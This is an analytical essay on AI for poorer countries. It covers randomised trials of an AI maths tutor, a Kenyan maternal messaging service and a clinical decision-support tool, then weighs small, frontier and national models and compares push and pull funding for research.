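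Between February and August 2023, pupils with Rori improved by 5.1 marks on a 35-mark test and the others by 2.1. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations, a large effect for education. Rori cost about $5 a pupil each year. The standard deviation of the pupils' marks also fell, from 8.7 to 7.3 with Rori and from 8.8 to 8.1 without it. If Rori mainly amplified ability, the marks should have spread out. However, some older pupils had full marks at the start and could not improve, which would also have narrowed the spread.

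The result is less certain than it looks. Henkel and colleagues analysed the pupils as if each had been in a separate lottery, although the lottery was between 11 schools. Pupils in the same school share teachers and timetables, so each extra pupil adds less information than a pupil from a new school would. A common correction is

effective number of pupils = actual number ÷ [1 + (pupils per school − 1) × r],

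where r measures how alike the results are within a school. The 477 pupils who took both tests averaged about 43 per school. If r were 0.1, they would count as only about 91 independent pupils, and the gain would be roughly twice the size of a typical chance difference instead of five times. The schools using Rori also lost 30 per cent of their pupils between the two tests, compared with 20 per cent in the other schools.

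Rori's pupils also got an extra hour of mathematics a week, and they might have made some of the same gain by spending it on an exercise book. *One Click Away* (2026), a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools, avoids this problem because pupils used an AI tutor called Khanmigo during remedial lessons they would have had anyway. It reports gains of only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Tennessee's pupils may also have had less to gain because they already had more help. J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* describes a pilot that researchers planned in 24 other schools to test whether Rori works outside the network that built it. They expected the gains to depend on how faithfully each school carried out the programme.

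Toyama could reply that Rori was amplifying a well-run school, since Rising Academies had supplied the phones, the study period and a teacher in the room. But every tool needs some support, so by that reasoning almost any success would count in favour of his rule. The rule is more useful when applied to each ability separately. Rori could substitute for a tutor who explains fractions, but it relied on a school to make children sit down twice a week. The Kenyan adviser could supply ideas but relied on the owner to judge them.

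Phones did better than laptops when they were used to provide what pupils lacked. In Botswana, families already had phones but had no teacher while Covid-19 kept schools closed, so teachers texted pupils weekly problems and phoned for 15 to 20 minutes to work through them. The Center for Global Development describes a randomised trial of this approach in which pupils made impressive gains from only about three hours of calls over eight weeks.

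### What trials of AI in health have found

Few of the many studies of AI in health care involve patients. The World Bank counted 9,762 studies of AI-based digital health tools. Only 57 of them tested frontline tools with real patients and health workers in low-resource settings, and only 17 provided evidence of cause and effect. Many of the others presumably describe how to build a model or how accurate it is, and that work has to come before a trial. Still, 17 studies are little evidence for uses that range from tuberculosis to childbirth.

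PROMPTS, a free text-message service for Kenyan mothers, had enrolled more than 750,000 women before its main trial began in late 2021. It sends advice and appointment reminders and lets women ask questions. Software sorts the questions by subject and urgency, answers about 86 per cent automatically and passes the rest to trained staff. For *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities. They invited the women at a randomly chosen half of the facilities to join PROMPTS, and about 85 per cent did.

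The researchers interviewed the women by phone late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth. Women from the PROMPTS facilities knew more, had prepared better for the birth, attended more routine appointments and took better care of their newborns. The gains were between 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Vatsa and colleagues found no clear improvement in whether women sought care for danger signs such as heavy bleeding, which is probably where advice would save the most lives.

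Small gains can be worthwhile if a service is cheap and reaches hundreds of thousands of women. But the women reported all of these results themselves, and the trial was too small to detect effects on health. It also tested the whole service, so it could not show whether the AI added any benefit beyond that of the reminders.

### Better plans, similar outcomes

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has gone furthest in testing whether AI helps patients. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years' training and often no senior colleague to ask. A tool called AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it has found no problem, and red warns of a possibly serious mistake. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of about 40,000 visits, reviewers found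 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the notes of officers who had the tool.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the trial that followed, in which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and checked 14 days later whether each patient's treatment had failed, for example because the patient had died or still had symptoms.

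| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the analysis | 4,654 | 4,693 |
| Treatment failures | 94 (2.0%) | 102 (2.2%) |

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool than without it, but some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23 per cent. Plausible results ranged from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase, so the trial did not show that patients benefited.

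The tool did improve officers' notes. Family doctors reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds that they approved of the treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs, or at detecting high blood pressure and malnutrition, so better notes may not always mean better treatment. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

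The model cost four cents a patient, and officers who used it spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. AI Consult might pay for itself even if it doesn't improve anyone's health, although the four cents excludes the cost of building and running the tool. Penda already audited its officers and gave them regular feedback, so clinics with lower standards might have more to gain.

One of the officers, Vyonne Njeri, described a possible benefit that a trial could easily miss. A four-month-old boy came in with what she took for a cold, and AI Consult prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Such cases may matter enormously but be too rare to affect the averages. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, says it would take about 139,000 people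 to detect a meaningful difference.

A standard approximation shows why the number is so large:

patients needed in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the average failure rate and d is the difference that researchers want to detect. To detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent, they would need about 75,000 patients in each group. For a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, 11,000 would do. A benefit has to be large, or the problem common, for a trial of ordinary size to find it.

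### How long does a trial result stay valid?

Penda's trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks. At that rate, enrolling 139,000 patients would take more than three years, and developers would have replaced the model several times by then. Even results from much smaller trials are out of date by the time they are published.

| Trial | When people used the tool | What it ran on | When the results appeared |
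|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTS | November 2021 to August 2022 | Language software from before ChatGPT | February 2025 |
| Rori | February to August 2023 | Language models and scripted lessons | February 2024 |
| AI Consult | April to July 2025 | GPT-4o | Summer 2026 |

Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" for this reason and expect newer models to do better. How much better depends on what limited the old one. The benefit of medical advice is roughly

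share of advice that is right × share that health workers follow × effect of following it.

A new model directly changes only the first term. At Penda, reviewers rated about 92 per cent of the advice behind 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate. If a perfect model raised this to 100 per cent and nothing else changed, the benefit would grow by only about a tenth. Officers fully followed the advice in 20 per cent of these cases and partly followed it in another 57 per cent, and the reviewers thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Persuading officers to follow good advice might therefore do more than improving the advice. This calculation leaves out problems that GPT-4o missed and a newer model might catch. Officers might also trust a tool more if it stopped interrupting them needlessly, since Njeri found its suggestions helpful only about half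 the time.

Some results will therefore become outdated sooner than others. If a trial failed because the model handled Swahili poorly, the finding may be obsolete within a year, but if it failed because teachers never opened the app or patients could not afford the drugs, the finding will probably hold for the next model. The Kenyan business adviser falls in between. Its weaker users might still choose badly from a newer model's suggestions, but they would have less to judge if the model first collected details of their cash and stock and then recommended a single step. Good results can also become outdated if a provider switches to a model that tutors worse or simply gives pupils the answers.

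Shorter trials can keep up with the technology. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes quick randomised trials that schools can run while an AI tutor is still changing, using a British AI tutor for science exams as an example. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) outlines a trial in Sierra Leone in which researchers assigned 48 mathematics classrooms either to use Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. But eight weeks may be too short to show whether benefits last, since the Indian stoves would also have looked promising at that point.

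A service could measure both early and long-term effects by continuing its trial as the technology changes. Gram Vikas could not build every stove at once, so a lottery was a fair way to decide who went first. An AI provider can release a new version to all its users at once, so it would have to withhold each one from a random half of them for a month or two. Penda needed only 2,000 records to detect better treatment plans, so a clinic network could repeat that comparison with every major change of model. It could also keep a small group without the tool for several years, if that was still ethical, to see whether the benefit lasted.

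Better treatment plans are a useful measure only if they lead to healthier patients, just as clean water at the pump mattered only if it stayed clean at home. Someone still needs to run a trial large enough to test whether better plans improve health. Ten clinic networks, each enrolling as fast as Penda did, could reach 139,000 patients in about four months, soon enough that clinics would still be using the model tested.

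## Should poorer countries aim for small AI, frontier AI or their own models?

A health ministry that wants AI in its clinics could put small specialised models on the clinics' phones, pay for access to a frontier model, or help build a national one. These options differ enormously in cost, and each makes the ministry depend on different people. Critics and defenders of appropriate technology argued for decades over a similar choice.

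### The charge of second-best technology

The oldest objection to the movement was that it offered poor countries second-best tools. At a 1968 conference in Oxford, some participants complained that "intermediate technology" sounded inferior, and "appropriate technology" became the substitute. According to Akubue's *Appropriate Technology for Socioeconomic Development in Third World Countries*, supporters hoped the new name would make the tools more acceptable to their intended users.

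Arghiri Emmanuel, a Greek-born Marxist economist, argued in *Appropriate or underdeveloped technology?* (1982) that technology tailored to underdeveloped countries would keep them underdeveloped. The blogger azaaad explains the reasoning in *The only way left to it is to set fire*, a commentary on a related essay. Under standard trade theory, a country with many workers and little capital should specialise in labour-intensive work. Emmanuel thought this advice trapped poor countries in unproductive industries. In rural India, for example, the same logic would favour kerosene lamps over power lines, because poor households buy too little electricity to repay the investment.

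Emmanuel therefore welcomed multinational companies that brought in advanced machinery whatever the local conditions. As further support, azaaad cites the early five-year plans of the Soviet Union and China, which invested heavily in supposedly inappropriate technology. Both countries built heavy industry quickly, but the Soviet plan also involved forced collectivisation and a famine that killed millions, so few governments would want to repeat it.

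Varma was more concerned about dependence. Multinationals sold their machinery as a package with services and spare equipment, and their contracts often restricted the buyer's own research. Varma saw no reason why they would behave better when selling small machines. Whatever Schumacher intended, his theory could also justify dumping outdated equipment on poor countries. Meanwhile, Indian farmers were trying hard to get modern machinery.

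Witold Rybczynski, an architecture professor, criticised the movement from within. Kirkus Reviews' *Taming the Tiger* describes him as a practitioner of appropriate technology. In *Paper Heroes* (1980) he reviewed several tools favourably but attacked the movement's "excessive claims and unsubstantiated promises" (quoted in Village Earth's *Background Reading*). He described biogas digesters in India and South Korea that people had abandoned because the digesters made too little gas or there was not enough dung.

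Akubue replies that India had installed about two million digesters since 1981, and that biogas provided the 485 people of one southern village, Pura, with cooking fuel, lighting, pumped water and fertiliser. Pura shows that digesters can work, but the national figure counts installations and does not show how many digesters were still making gas.

### How defenders replied

Willoughby, quoted by Akubue, thought it "doubly absurd" to call an inferior technology appropriate. That follows from his definition, but an official can still choose a poor tool and call it appropriate.

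Schumacher's own reply was stronger. He pointed out that the people who insisted on the best technology were seldom the poorest, who had neither the best nor the second best. A farmer with a hand hoe gains from an ox plough even if a tractor would be better. Schumacher compared the plough with the hoe the farmer already had, rather than with the tractor as his critics did. His comparison is the right one if the farmer has no prospect of a tractor, but it is less convincing if money spent on ploughs delays the tractors.

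Akubue quotes Barrett Hazeltine and Christopher Bull, who found no evidence that starting with simple tools prevents a country from moving on to complex technology, and much evidence that it makes the move easier. He also describes China's policy of "walking on two legs", under which the cities built large modern factories while rural workshops used simpler methods and factory scrap. But the economist Dwight Perkins, whom Akubue also cites, concluded that the workshops depended on the success of large-scale urban industry. China's experience therefore supports using both kinds of technology, as Akubue recommends, rather than simple tools alone.

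Frances Stewart's distinction between two reasons for abandoning a machine helps to identify truly second-best technology. In Village Earth's summary, rich countries abandon some machines only because wages have risen or tastes have changed, and these may still be a good choice where wages are low. They abandon others because a better design has replaced them, and those may be obsolete everywhere. By this test, a small AI model is a sensible choice if it reduces the need for something its users lack, such as a reliable connection. An old model that is both worse and more expensive than a new one is a bad choice in any country.

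### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) advises poorer countries to first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local languages, laws and needs, and only later advance the technology by building frontier models and the data centres that run them. Each step needs more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before. The Bank expects adaptation to bring the largest benefits and thinks frontier models are out of reach for most developing countries in the near future.

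Some historical evidence supports this advice. The World Bank argues that the countries that gained most from steam power, electricity and computers were not always the ones that invented them. The appropriate technology movement had its own example in Argentina, which copied an American design for windmills that pump water. By the mid-1980s Argentina had about 60,000 of them working and had become the world's leading producer, according to a study that Village Earth summarises.

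One of Emmanuel's arguments unexpectedly supports the Bank's position. As azaaad explains, Emmanuel thought poor countries should import technology because rich countries' governments pay for much of the research, so buyers pay less than the full cost. Japan and Italy had done well by copying. Similarly, when a company spends billions of dollars training an AI model and then publishes its weights, a developer in Nairobi can adapt the model without repaying any of that money.

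Small AI is the World Bank's main way of pursuing this strategy. The Bank says that most of the gains already visible in public services come from predictive AI, which forecasts or assigns scores instead of writing text. In the Indian state of Telangana, for example, farmers who received AI weather forecasts changed their plans. Some spent up to a third more on their farms, and others saved as much as $560, though the typical farmer probably gained less.

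A country could also get stuck at the first step, because using a foreign chatbot teaches civil servants how to ask questions but doesn't train anyone to build or test a model. More than 80 countries had national AI strategies by mid-2026, but the World Bank found that Rwanda was the only low-income country, out of 25, that had one. Countries without a strategy may find it harder to plan the later steps, though having one proves little by itself.

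### The case for full access to the frontier

One argument for full access to frontier models is competition. A software firm in Dhaka bids against firms that use the best AI available, whereas a farmer who sells at the village market can do well with basic advice.

Suppose a programmer completes ten jobs a month with a frontier model that costs $100 a month, or eight with a small model that costs $10. If the programmer earns $1,000 a month, each job costs $110 with the frontier model and $126 with the small one. The frontier model is the cheaper choice whenever

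(wage + $100) ÷ 10 < (wage + $10) ÷ 8, which means a wage above $350 a month.

As with the brickworks, the best tool depends on wages. At wages below $350, the small model is cheaper per job. But the frontier model can be the better choice at wages far below American ones, because the firm can use it without buying a data centre. An employer who also values speed would choose the frontier model at even lower wages.

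Full access also lets people use AI for things that no ministry or donor planned. A model that recognises cassava disease cannot explain a land contract or help a nurse draft a letter. People with only narrow tools must wait for someone to build a new one for each problem. This argument would have appealed to many of the Indian and African delegates at Cambridge in 1964.

However, access alone will not supply missing local data or make a service affordable. The economist Rodrik (2022) counts the ability to adopt rich countries' inventions as an important advantage, but warns that these inventions may be "at best a mixed blessing".

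### The case for national models

Supporters of national or regional models want to depend less on American and Chinese companies. Nicolas Jequier, who edited a book on appropriate technology for the OECD in 1976, warned that poor countries would remain as dependent as before if groups from rich countries did most of the movement's research. A project that puts a foreign model on a cheap phone may suit its users well without giving their country any of the skills needed to replace the model.

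Dependence can also become harder to escape over time. Village Earth describes Stewart's argument that once a country's consumers, infrastructure and cities have grown up around foreign technology, a local alternative may be unable to compete even if it would be better for society. A tax office that has trained its staff to use one company's AI and built all its software around that AI faces the same problem. The World Bank shares this concern and wants national systems to work with several platforms and providers.

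A national team can also do work that foreign companies neglect. It can collect speech in a language with few wealthy speakers, test imported models on local law, and train engineers who later start companies. These benefits might justify some public spending even if the team's model never matches frontier models.

Emmanuel, however, doubted that the nationality of a company's owners mattered much. azaaad recounts Emmanuel's comparison of Canada, where foreigners owned two thirds of the capital, with India, where local capitalists owned almost all of industry, yet Canada was far richer. This shows that a country can prosper under foreign ownership, though Canada had other advantages, including a long alliance with most owners' home country. Foreign owners also could not withdraw their factories from Canada overnight, whereas an AI provider can withdraw access to a model that quickly.

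### When is a small model good enough?

A small model can match a large one when the task is narrow, the possible answers are few and there are plenty of training examples. Sorting messages is one such task, and the Kenyan service PROMPTS did it with software that predated ChatGPT. InkubaLM, a model for five African languages from the South African company Lelapa AI, has only 0.4 billion parameters, but its developers reported in 2024 that it beat many larger models at judging whether a text was positive or negative. They compared it with other open-weight models, so the result does not show that it could match frontier models.

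Small models do worse when a task needs broad knowledge, as Gemma 4 12B did on the test of teaching children to read Swahili. Further training on Swahili lessons might narrow its gap with larger models, but it would not help the model answer questions about malaria.

A small model's great advantage is that it can work offline. Rethink Priorities prefers offline tools to subsidising internet access or building new networks. It also sees a possible role for "AI in a box", a mid-range server that a project could install on site, though it is unsure what the servers would cost or how many projects would want them. Rethink Priorities is less confident in its solutions to infrastructure problems than in those for the other barriers it examined. It also notes that poor connections are mainly a problem for services that send sound, images or video, so the case for an offline text chatbot is weaker.

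Whether to go offline depends on how often the connection fails and how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose an online model is right 92 per cent of the time, and an offline model is right 66 per cent of the time on a phone that works 95 per cent of the time. If wrong answers do no harm, the offline model gives more useful answers whenever

share of time online < 0.95 × 0.66 ÷ 0.92, or about 68 per cent.

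Now suppose a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The net benefit per answer is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84 online and 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 offline. The offline model is then the better choice only if

share of time online < 0.95 × 0.32 ÷ 0.84, or about 36 per cent.

Offline tools are therefore easier to justify for practising arithmetic than for choosing a drug dose. A project can also combine offline and online tools, with a small model on the phone answering routine questions and saving difficult ones until a connection returns.

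Rethink Priorities says that existing software is often good enough to improve on having no doctor or other expert. This is Schumacher's comparison with the hoe, and it is reasonable where there is no expert. A clinic that already has a competent health worker needs a better tool, because bad advice could make the worker's decisions worse.

### Does a phone call remove the choice?

Schumacher was concerned that a poor worker could not afford a £1,000 workplace. A farmer who phones a frontier model, however, uses equipment worth billions of dollars and pays only for the call. The Bank's definition of small AI can include such a service, because only the part the farmer uses has to be small. A ministry can therefore follow the Bank's advice and still choose a frontier model.

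In the earlier illustration of a crop-advice service, the model cost 20 cents per user per year. A frontier model at ten times that price would add $1.80. The yearly cost of the phone service would rise by about 15 per cent, from $12.20 to $14.00, so the better model would be worth buying if it raised a farmer's income by even $2. The cost of the text service would rise by 55 per cent, from $3.30 to $5.10, so a project that reaches people by text has more reason to save money on the model.

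The call does not remove the choice for everyone. It requires a phone and a network, and software has to turn the farmer's speech into text before the model can answer. If the software does not understand her dialect, even the most capable model will answer the wrong question. An ordinary call also cannot carry a photograph of a diseased leaf. For an X-ray machine in a village without a signal, a small model running on the machine may be the only kind that works.

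Fine-tuning can also make the choice less stark. Rethink Priorities recommends that charities fine-tune existing frontier models for languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Swahili, and collect raw data for languages with less. It is more confident in fine-tuning than in any other remedy it rates. But the leading models already read Swahili well, so fine-tuning may do more for cheaper models or for speech.

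### What national models have cost and achieved

Projects called "national models" vary widely in how they are built. The World Bank says that Sarvam AI and InkubaLM started from scratch, while SEA-LION, for Southeast Asian languages, and Latam-GPT, for Latin America, built on existing open models.

| Model | Led from | Starting point | Scale or public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's models | India | From scratch | 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips for six months under a government scheme |
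| InkubaLM | South Africa | From scratch | 0.4 billion parameters |
| SEA-LION | Singapore | At first from scratch, later open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba | Part of a national programme worth S$70 million, then about US$52 million |
| Latam-GPT | Chile | Meta's open model Llama | About $550,000 for the first version |

These amounts show that adapting a model is much cheaper than building one, but they cover different things, so they don't show which project was the most efficient. Running 4,096 chips for six months takes about 18 million chip-hours, which would cost $36 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That is about 65 times the cost of Latam-GPT's first version. The same money would buy 18 billion answers at $0.002 each, or about a dozen for each person in India.

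The results so far favour adapting existing models. Sarvam's models scored lower than Google's general-purpose Gemma even on tests in Indian languages. SEA-LION's developers trained their first models from scratch but then switched to improving other companies' open models, which suggests they found this a better use of their money. These results don't count the engineers the projects trained or the datasets other developers can now use. A fair evaluation would include those benefits and compare them with what the same engineers could have achieved by adapting a foreign model.

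A national model also leaves a country partly dependent on foreign technology. India used American-designed chips to train Sarvam's models. Latam-GPT started from an American model, and its developers trained the first version on Amazon's computers. Even a country that keeps its own copy of such a model may need foreign suppliers to train the next one.

### How likely is a cut-off?

Governments and companies have restricted access to American technology in recent years. OpenAI blocked developers in China from connecting their software to its models in July 2024. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India, but the next administration dropped it in May. That July, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds a large stake, after the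 European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

These cases suggest that a complete cut-off is unlikely for a country on good terms with Washington, and that restrictions on particular companies or chips are more likely, though they do not give a probability for either. Nayara's case also shows that an organisation can lose its software because of a dispute that does not involve its own government. The risk varies between countries. The World Bank finds that the countries that signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips and AI, have strong defence, economic and trade ties with the United States. Many poorer countries have weaker ties, and so less assurance of continued access.

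A government can estimate what protection is worth even if it is unsure of the risk:

expected yearly loss = chance of a cut-off in a year × yearly value of the service × years needed to replace it.

Suppose a country's AI services are worth $50 million a year and would take a year to replace. If the chance of a cut-off is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is $1 million a year. Keeping a tested open-weight model on standby could shorten the replacement time to a month and reduce the expected loss to about $83,000. The standby would be worth up to about $917,000 a year, which could pay for servers and several engineers but not for a $36 million training run. If the chance of a cut-off were 20 per cent, the standby would be worth up to about $9.2 million a year, and a group of neighbouring countries might reasonably share the cost of a larger project.

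The calculation assumes that the standby model is nearly as good as the one it replaces, an assumption that may become less realistic. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. If companies stop publishing good models, the standby will fall further behind each year. Neighbouring countries would then have a stronger reason to train a model together.

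### Where the old charge fits small AI

Emmanuel's objection applies to small AI when a cheap tool becomes the most that poor people can get. A health ministry might give its city hospitals a frontier model and its village clinics a much weaker one, even though the clinics have a good connection and the better model would cost only $1.80 more per user. The objection also applies if a donor pays for an offline app and the project keeps using it after internet access arrives.

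It also fits industries that compete abroad. Advising a Kenyan software exporter to use only simple, low-cost tools would not protect jobs if its customers moved to a firm with better tools. Varma's objection applies when foreign suppliers provide a small AI tool on terms that stop local developers from studying or replacing it.

The objection does not apply when a narrow tool does its job as well as a larger one would. A tuberculosis scanner that works without a signal, for example, is no worse for being unable to do other tasks. Nor does the objection apply to the many services that let people use a large model through an ordinary phone call. A farmer with a basic handset may be using the same model as a company in California.

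Countries also have less reason to fear falling permanently behind with software than with machinery. A country that spent its savings on workplaces that cost £100 each to equip could not spend them again on £1,000 ones. But a crop-advice service can switch to a better model without replacing its users' phones, if its contract and budget allow.

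## Can public money change what gets invented for poorer countries?

A crop-advice service can switch to a better model only if somebody has built one that suits its farmers. The seed company in the earlier example had no reason to do comparable work for the poor region, because research on the region's pest would cost $50 million and bring in an expected $15 million. A government or foundation could make up the $35 million difference through push funding, which pays for the research itself, or through pull funding. With pull funding, the funder promises to pay for a result, for example by committing to buy a product that does not yet exist.

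### Paying for research or paying for results

A push grant of $35 million, paid whether or not the company produced a resistant seed, would let the company break even on average. A prize would have to be $70 million, because the company has only an even chance of winning it. The funder expects to spend $35 million either way, but a prize moves some of the risk of failure from the funder to the company.

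The choice between a grant and a prize matters most when researchers know more about their chances of success than the funder does. If they privately put those chances at one in ten, they might still accept a grant that covered all their costs. But they would ignore the prize, which would be worth only $7 million to them on average, plus $3 million from sales.

Pull funding fails in other circumstances. A small laboratory may be unable to borrow $50 million against a prize it might win in eight years, and its lenders may doubt that a later government would pay. The funder also has to describe the result before anyone has produced it, which is easier for a seed that resists the stalk borer than for a good mathematics lesson. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) recommends pull funding as a supplement to research grants rather than a replacement.

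### Rice and wheat from central laboratories

The strongest precedent for push funding is the Green Revolution. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations and several aid agencies paid for an international rice institute, founded in the Philippines in 1960, and a maize and wheat centre, founded in Mexico in 1967. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) attributes the donors' interest partly to humanitarian concern and partly to fear of rural revolutions during the Cold War.

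Traditional rice and wheat plants are tall and topple over when farmers fertilise them heavily. Breeders at the centres developed shorter plants with stiff stalks, which put more of their energy into grain and could support its weight. They worked on a scale that no national programme in a poor country had attempted. Around 1960, India's entire rice programme made a few dozen crosses between varieties each year, while the institute in the Philippines averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years.

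The centres gave their varieties away, and national programmes bred them further to suit local conditions. Many farmers got the seed from one another. By 1977–78, high-yielding varieties covered about two thirds of the wheat land in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan.

Schumacher wanted tools that local people could make with little skill, whereas no village could have run this breeding programme. But rice and wheat farmers could grow the resulting varieties without needing spare parts, and could save some of the harvest as seed.

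Gollin and colleagues estimated the effect with data from 90 developing countries. Within each country, they compared crops that had received high-yielding varieties with crops that had not, so a drought or a change of government that affected all crops alike would not distort the result. They then weighted the gains by what each country grew beforehand. For example, if new varieties raised wheat yields by 60 per cent and cassava yields by 10 per cent, a country with 70 per cent wheat and 30 per cent cassava would gain 45 per cent, while a country with the opposite mix would gain 25 per cent.

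"Two Blades of Grass" estimates that high-yielding crop varieties raised food-crop yields in the developing world by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, it estimates, income per person there would have been 17 per cent lower in 2010. The average loss would have been $1,273 per person, but only $392 in today's least developed countries. The combined loss from 1965 to 2010 would have been $83 trillion. By comparison, CGIAR, the network of research centres that grew out of IRRI in the Philippines and CIMMYT in Mexico, now spends nearly $1 billion a year.

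The income estimate is less certain than the yield estimate. It would be too high if Asia's rice and wheat growers also prospered for other reasons the study did not fully account for. Gollin also sat on the research network's own impact assessment panel while writing early drafts. Still, the estimated benefit is so much larger than the cost that the investment would look excellent even if the estimate were far too high.

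Critics object more to how the gains were distributed and to the environmental damage. The varieties did best with fertiliser and reliable water, which favoured farmers who could afford them. Decades of pumping groundwater to irrigate rice and wheat have lowered the water table in India's Punjab, a loss that income figures leave out. But Gollin and colleagues found that higher yields tended to reduce the amount of land farmed.

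The gains also varied by crop. Sorghum and millet had few high-yielding varieties until the 1980s, and most root crops had few until even later, so regions that depended on these crops gained late or little. Breeders in rich countries had already spent decades improving rice, wheat and maize, and the new centres could start from their best plants, but they had no such head start with cassava. Public money did redirect invention, though results came fastest where the centres could build on research done for richer countries.

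### A promise to buy a vaccine

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, when it was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against it. Donors would pay extra for the first doses, and in return companies would keep supplying poor countries for years at a lower price (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011, *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*).

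Without such a promise, companies had two reasons to hesitate. Poor countries could pay little, and once a company had built a factory, it would struggle to resist demands for a lower price. Economists call the second difficulty the hold-up problem, and a company that foresees it will build a smaller factory or none at all.

Planners expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that signed a ten-year contract to supply X million doses a year, at no more than $3.50 each, would receive

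share of the fund = X ÷ 200.

GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year. Each therefore secured 15 per cent (30 ÷ 200) of the $1.5 billion, or $225 million, which donors paid as a top-up on the early doses. A top-up of $3.50 a dose, for instance, would cover about 64 million doses, or a little over two years' supply. If a company sold all 300 million doses over ten years at the maximum price of $3.50, it would also earn $1.05 billion from ordinary sales. Including the top-up, it would receive an average of $4.25 a dose.

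Kremer and colleagues explain that if donors had added a fixed sum to every dose, a sole supplier with a small factory could have slowly collected the whole fund. To prevent this, the rule rewarded promised supply. A company that promised only 10 million doses a year would get $75 million, however long it kept selling them.

By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues report an estimate that it has saved 700,000 lives. That figure includes any lives the vaccine would have saved without the commitment, so the commitment's own effect may be smaller.

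The money probably didn't speed up invention much at first, because a vaccine against the strains common in rich countries was already on sale and versions covering poor countries' strains were in late trials. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019. Money the fund had held back for later entrants may have encouraged the institute, but the institute had also received substantial push funding.

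The evidence that the commitment sped up supply is better. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi, the international vaccine fund, bought both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster, and shortages were less severe. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. A comparison of two vaccines can't rule out other explanations, such as differences in manufacturing.

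Campaigners also argued that $3.50 was well above the cost of production. The price later fell to $2.90 and both companies stayed, so at least one of them would probably have accepted less from the start. On 160 million doses, that 60-cent difference comes to $96 million a year. Kremer and two colleagues, all of whom had helped design the scheme, reply that offering too little is the worse mistake. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 per cent risk of companies refusing. That threshold depends heavily on what else the savings could have bought.

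### Which lever suits which gap in AI?

AI development already resembles the rice institute's work in one way, because a few companies train the expensive models and local teams can adapt those with open weights. But donors told the institute to breed rice for poor countries, while AI companies choose their own priorities.

| What public money pays for | Gap it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
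| Recordings, texts and pictures | Speech, dialects, local diseases | The data do not resemble real use |
| A public test | Faults that developers could fix but have not noticed | Developers train on the questions |
| Services a ministry buys now | Existing AI that needs local adaptation | Officials choose whatever demonstrates well |
| A promise to buy a future product | A missing product with a measurable result | A product meets the specification but not the need |

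Push funding suits data because many teams can use the same dataset. Suppose a collection of spoken Hausa costs $500,000 and is worth $20,000 to each of fifty teams. No team would pay for it alone, but it would be worth $1 million to them together. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has built shared datasets for African languages since 2019, largely with volunteers. India's government launched BHASHINI in 2022 to collect speech and text in Indian languages and offer translation and speech tools for public services. Where local data are missing, such as pictures of crop diseases, Rethink Priorities favours paying local teams to create them, for example while delivering a service.

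A funder can count hours of recorded speech much more easily than it can judge how useful they are. Recordings of volunteers reading aloud in a quiet room will do little to prepare a model for a farmer calling from beside a noisy diesel pump. Recording some speech over ordinary phone lines would cost more per hour but might improve the service more.

Public tests cost even less, and they work partly like a prize because developers whose models score well gain reputation and sales. They are most useful when a company already serves a language but has never checked how well. A test will not persuade a company to serve a language whose speakers bring it no income or prestige. Testers need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, since a model trained on the answers can score well without having improved.

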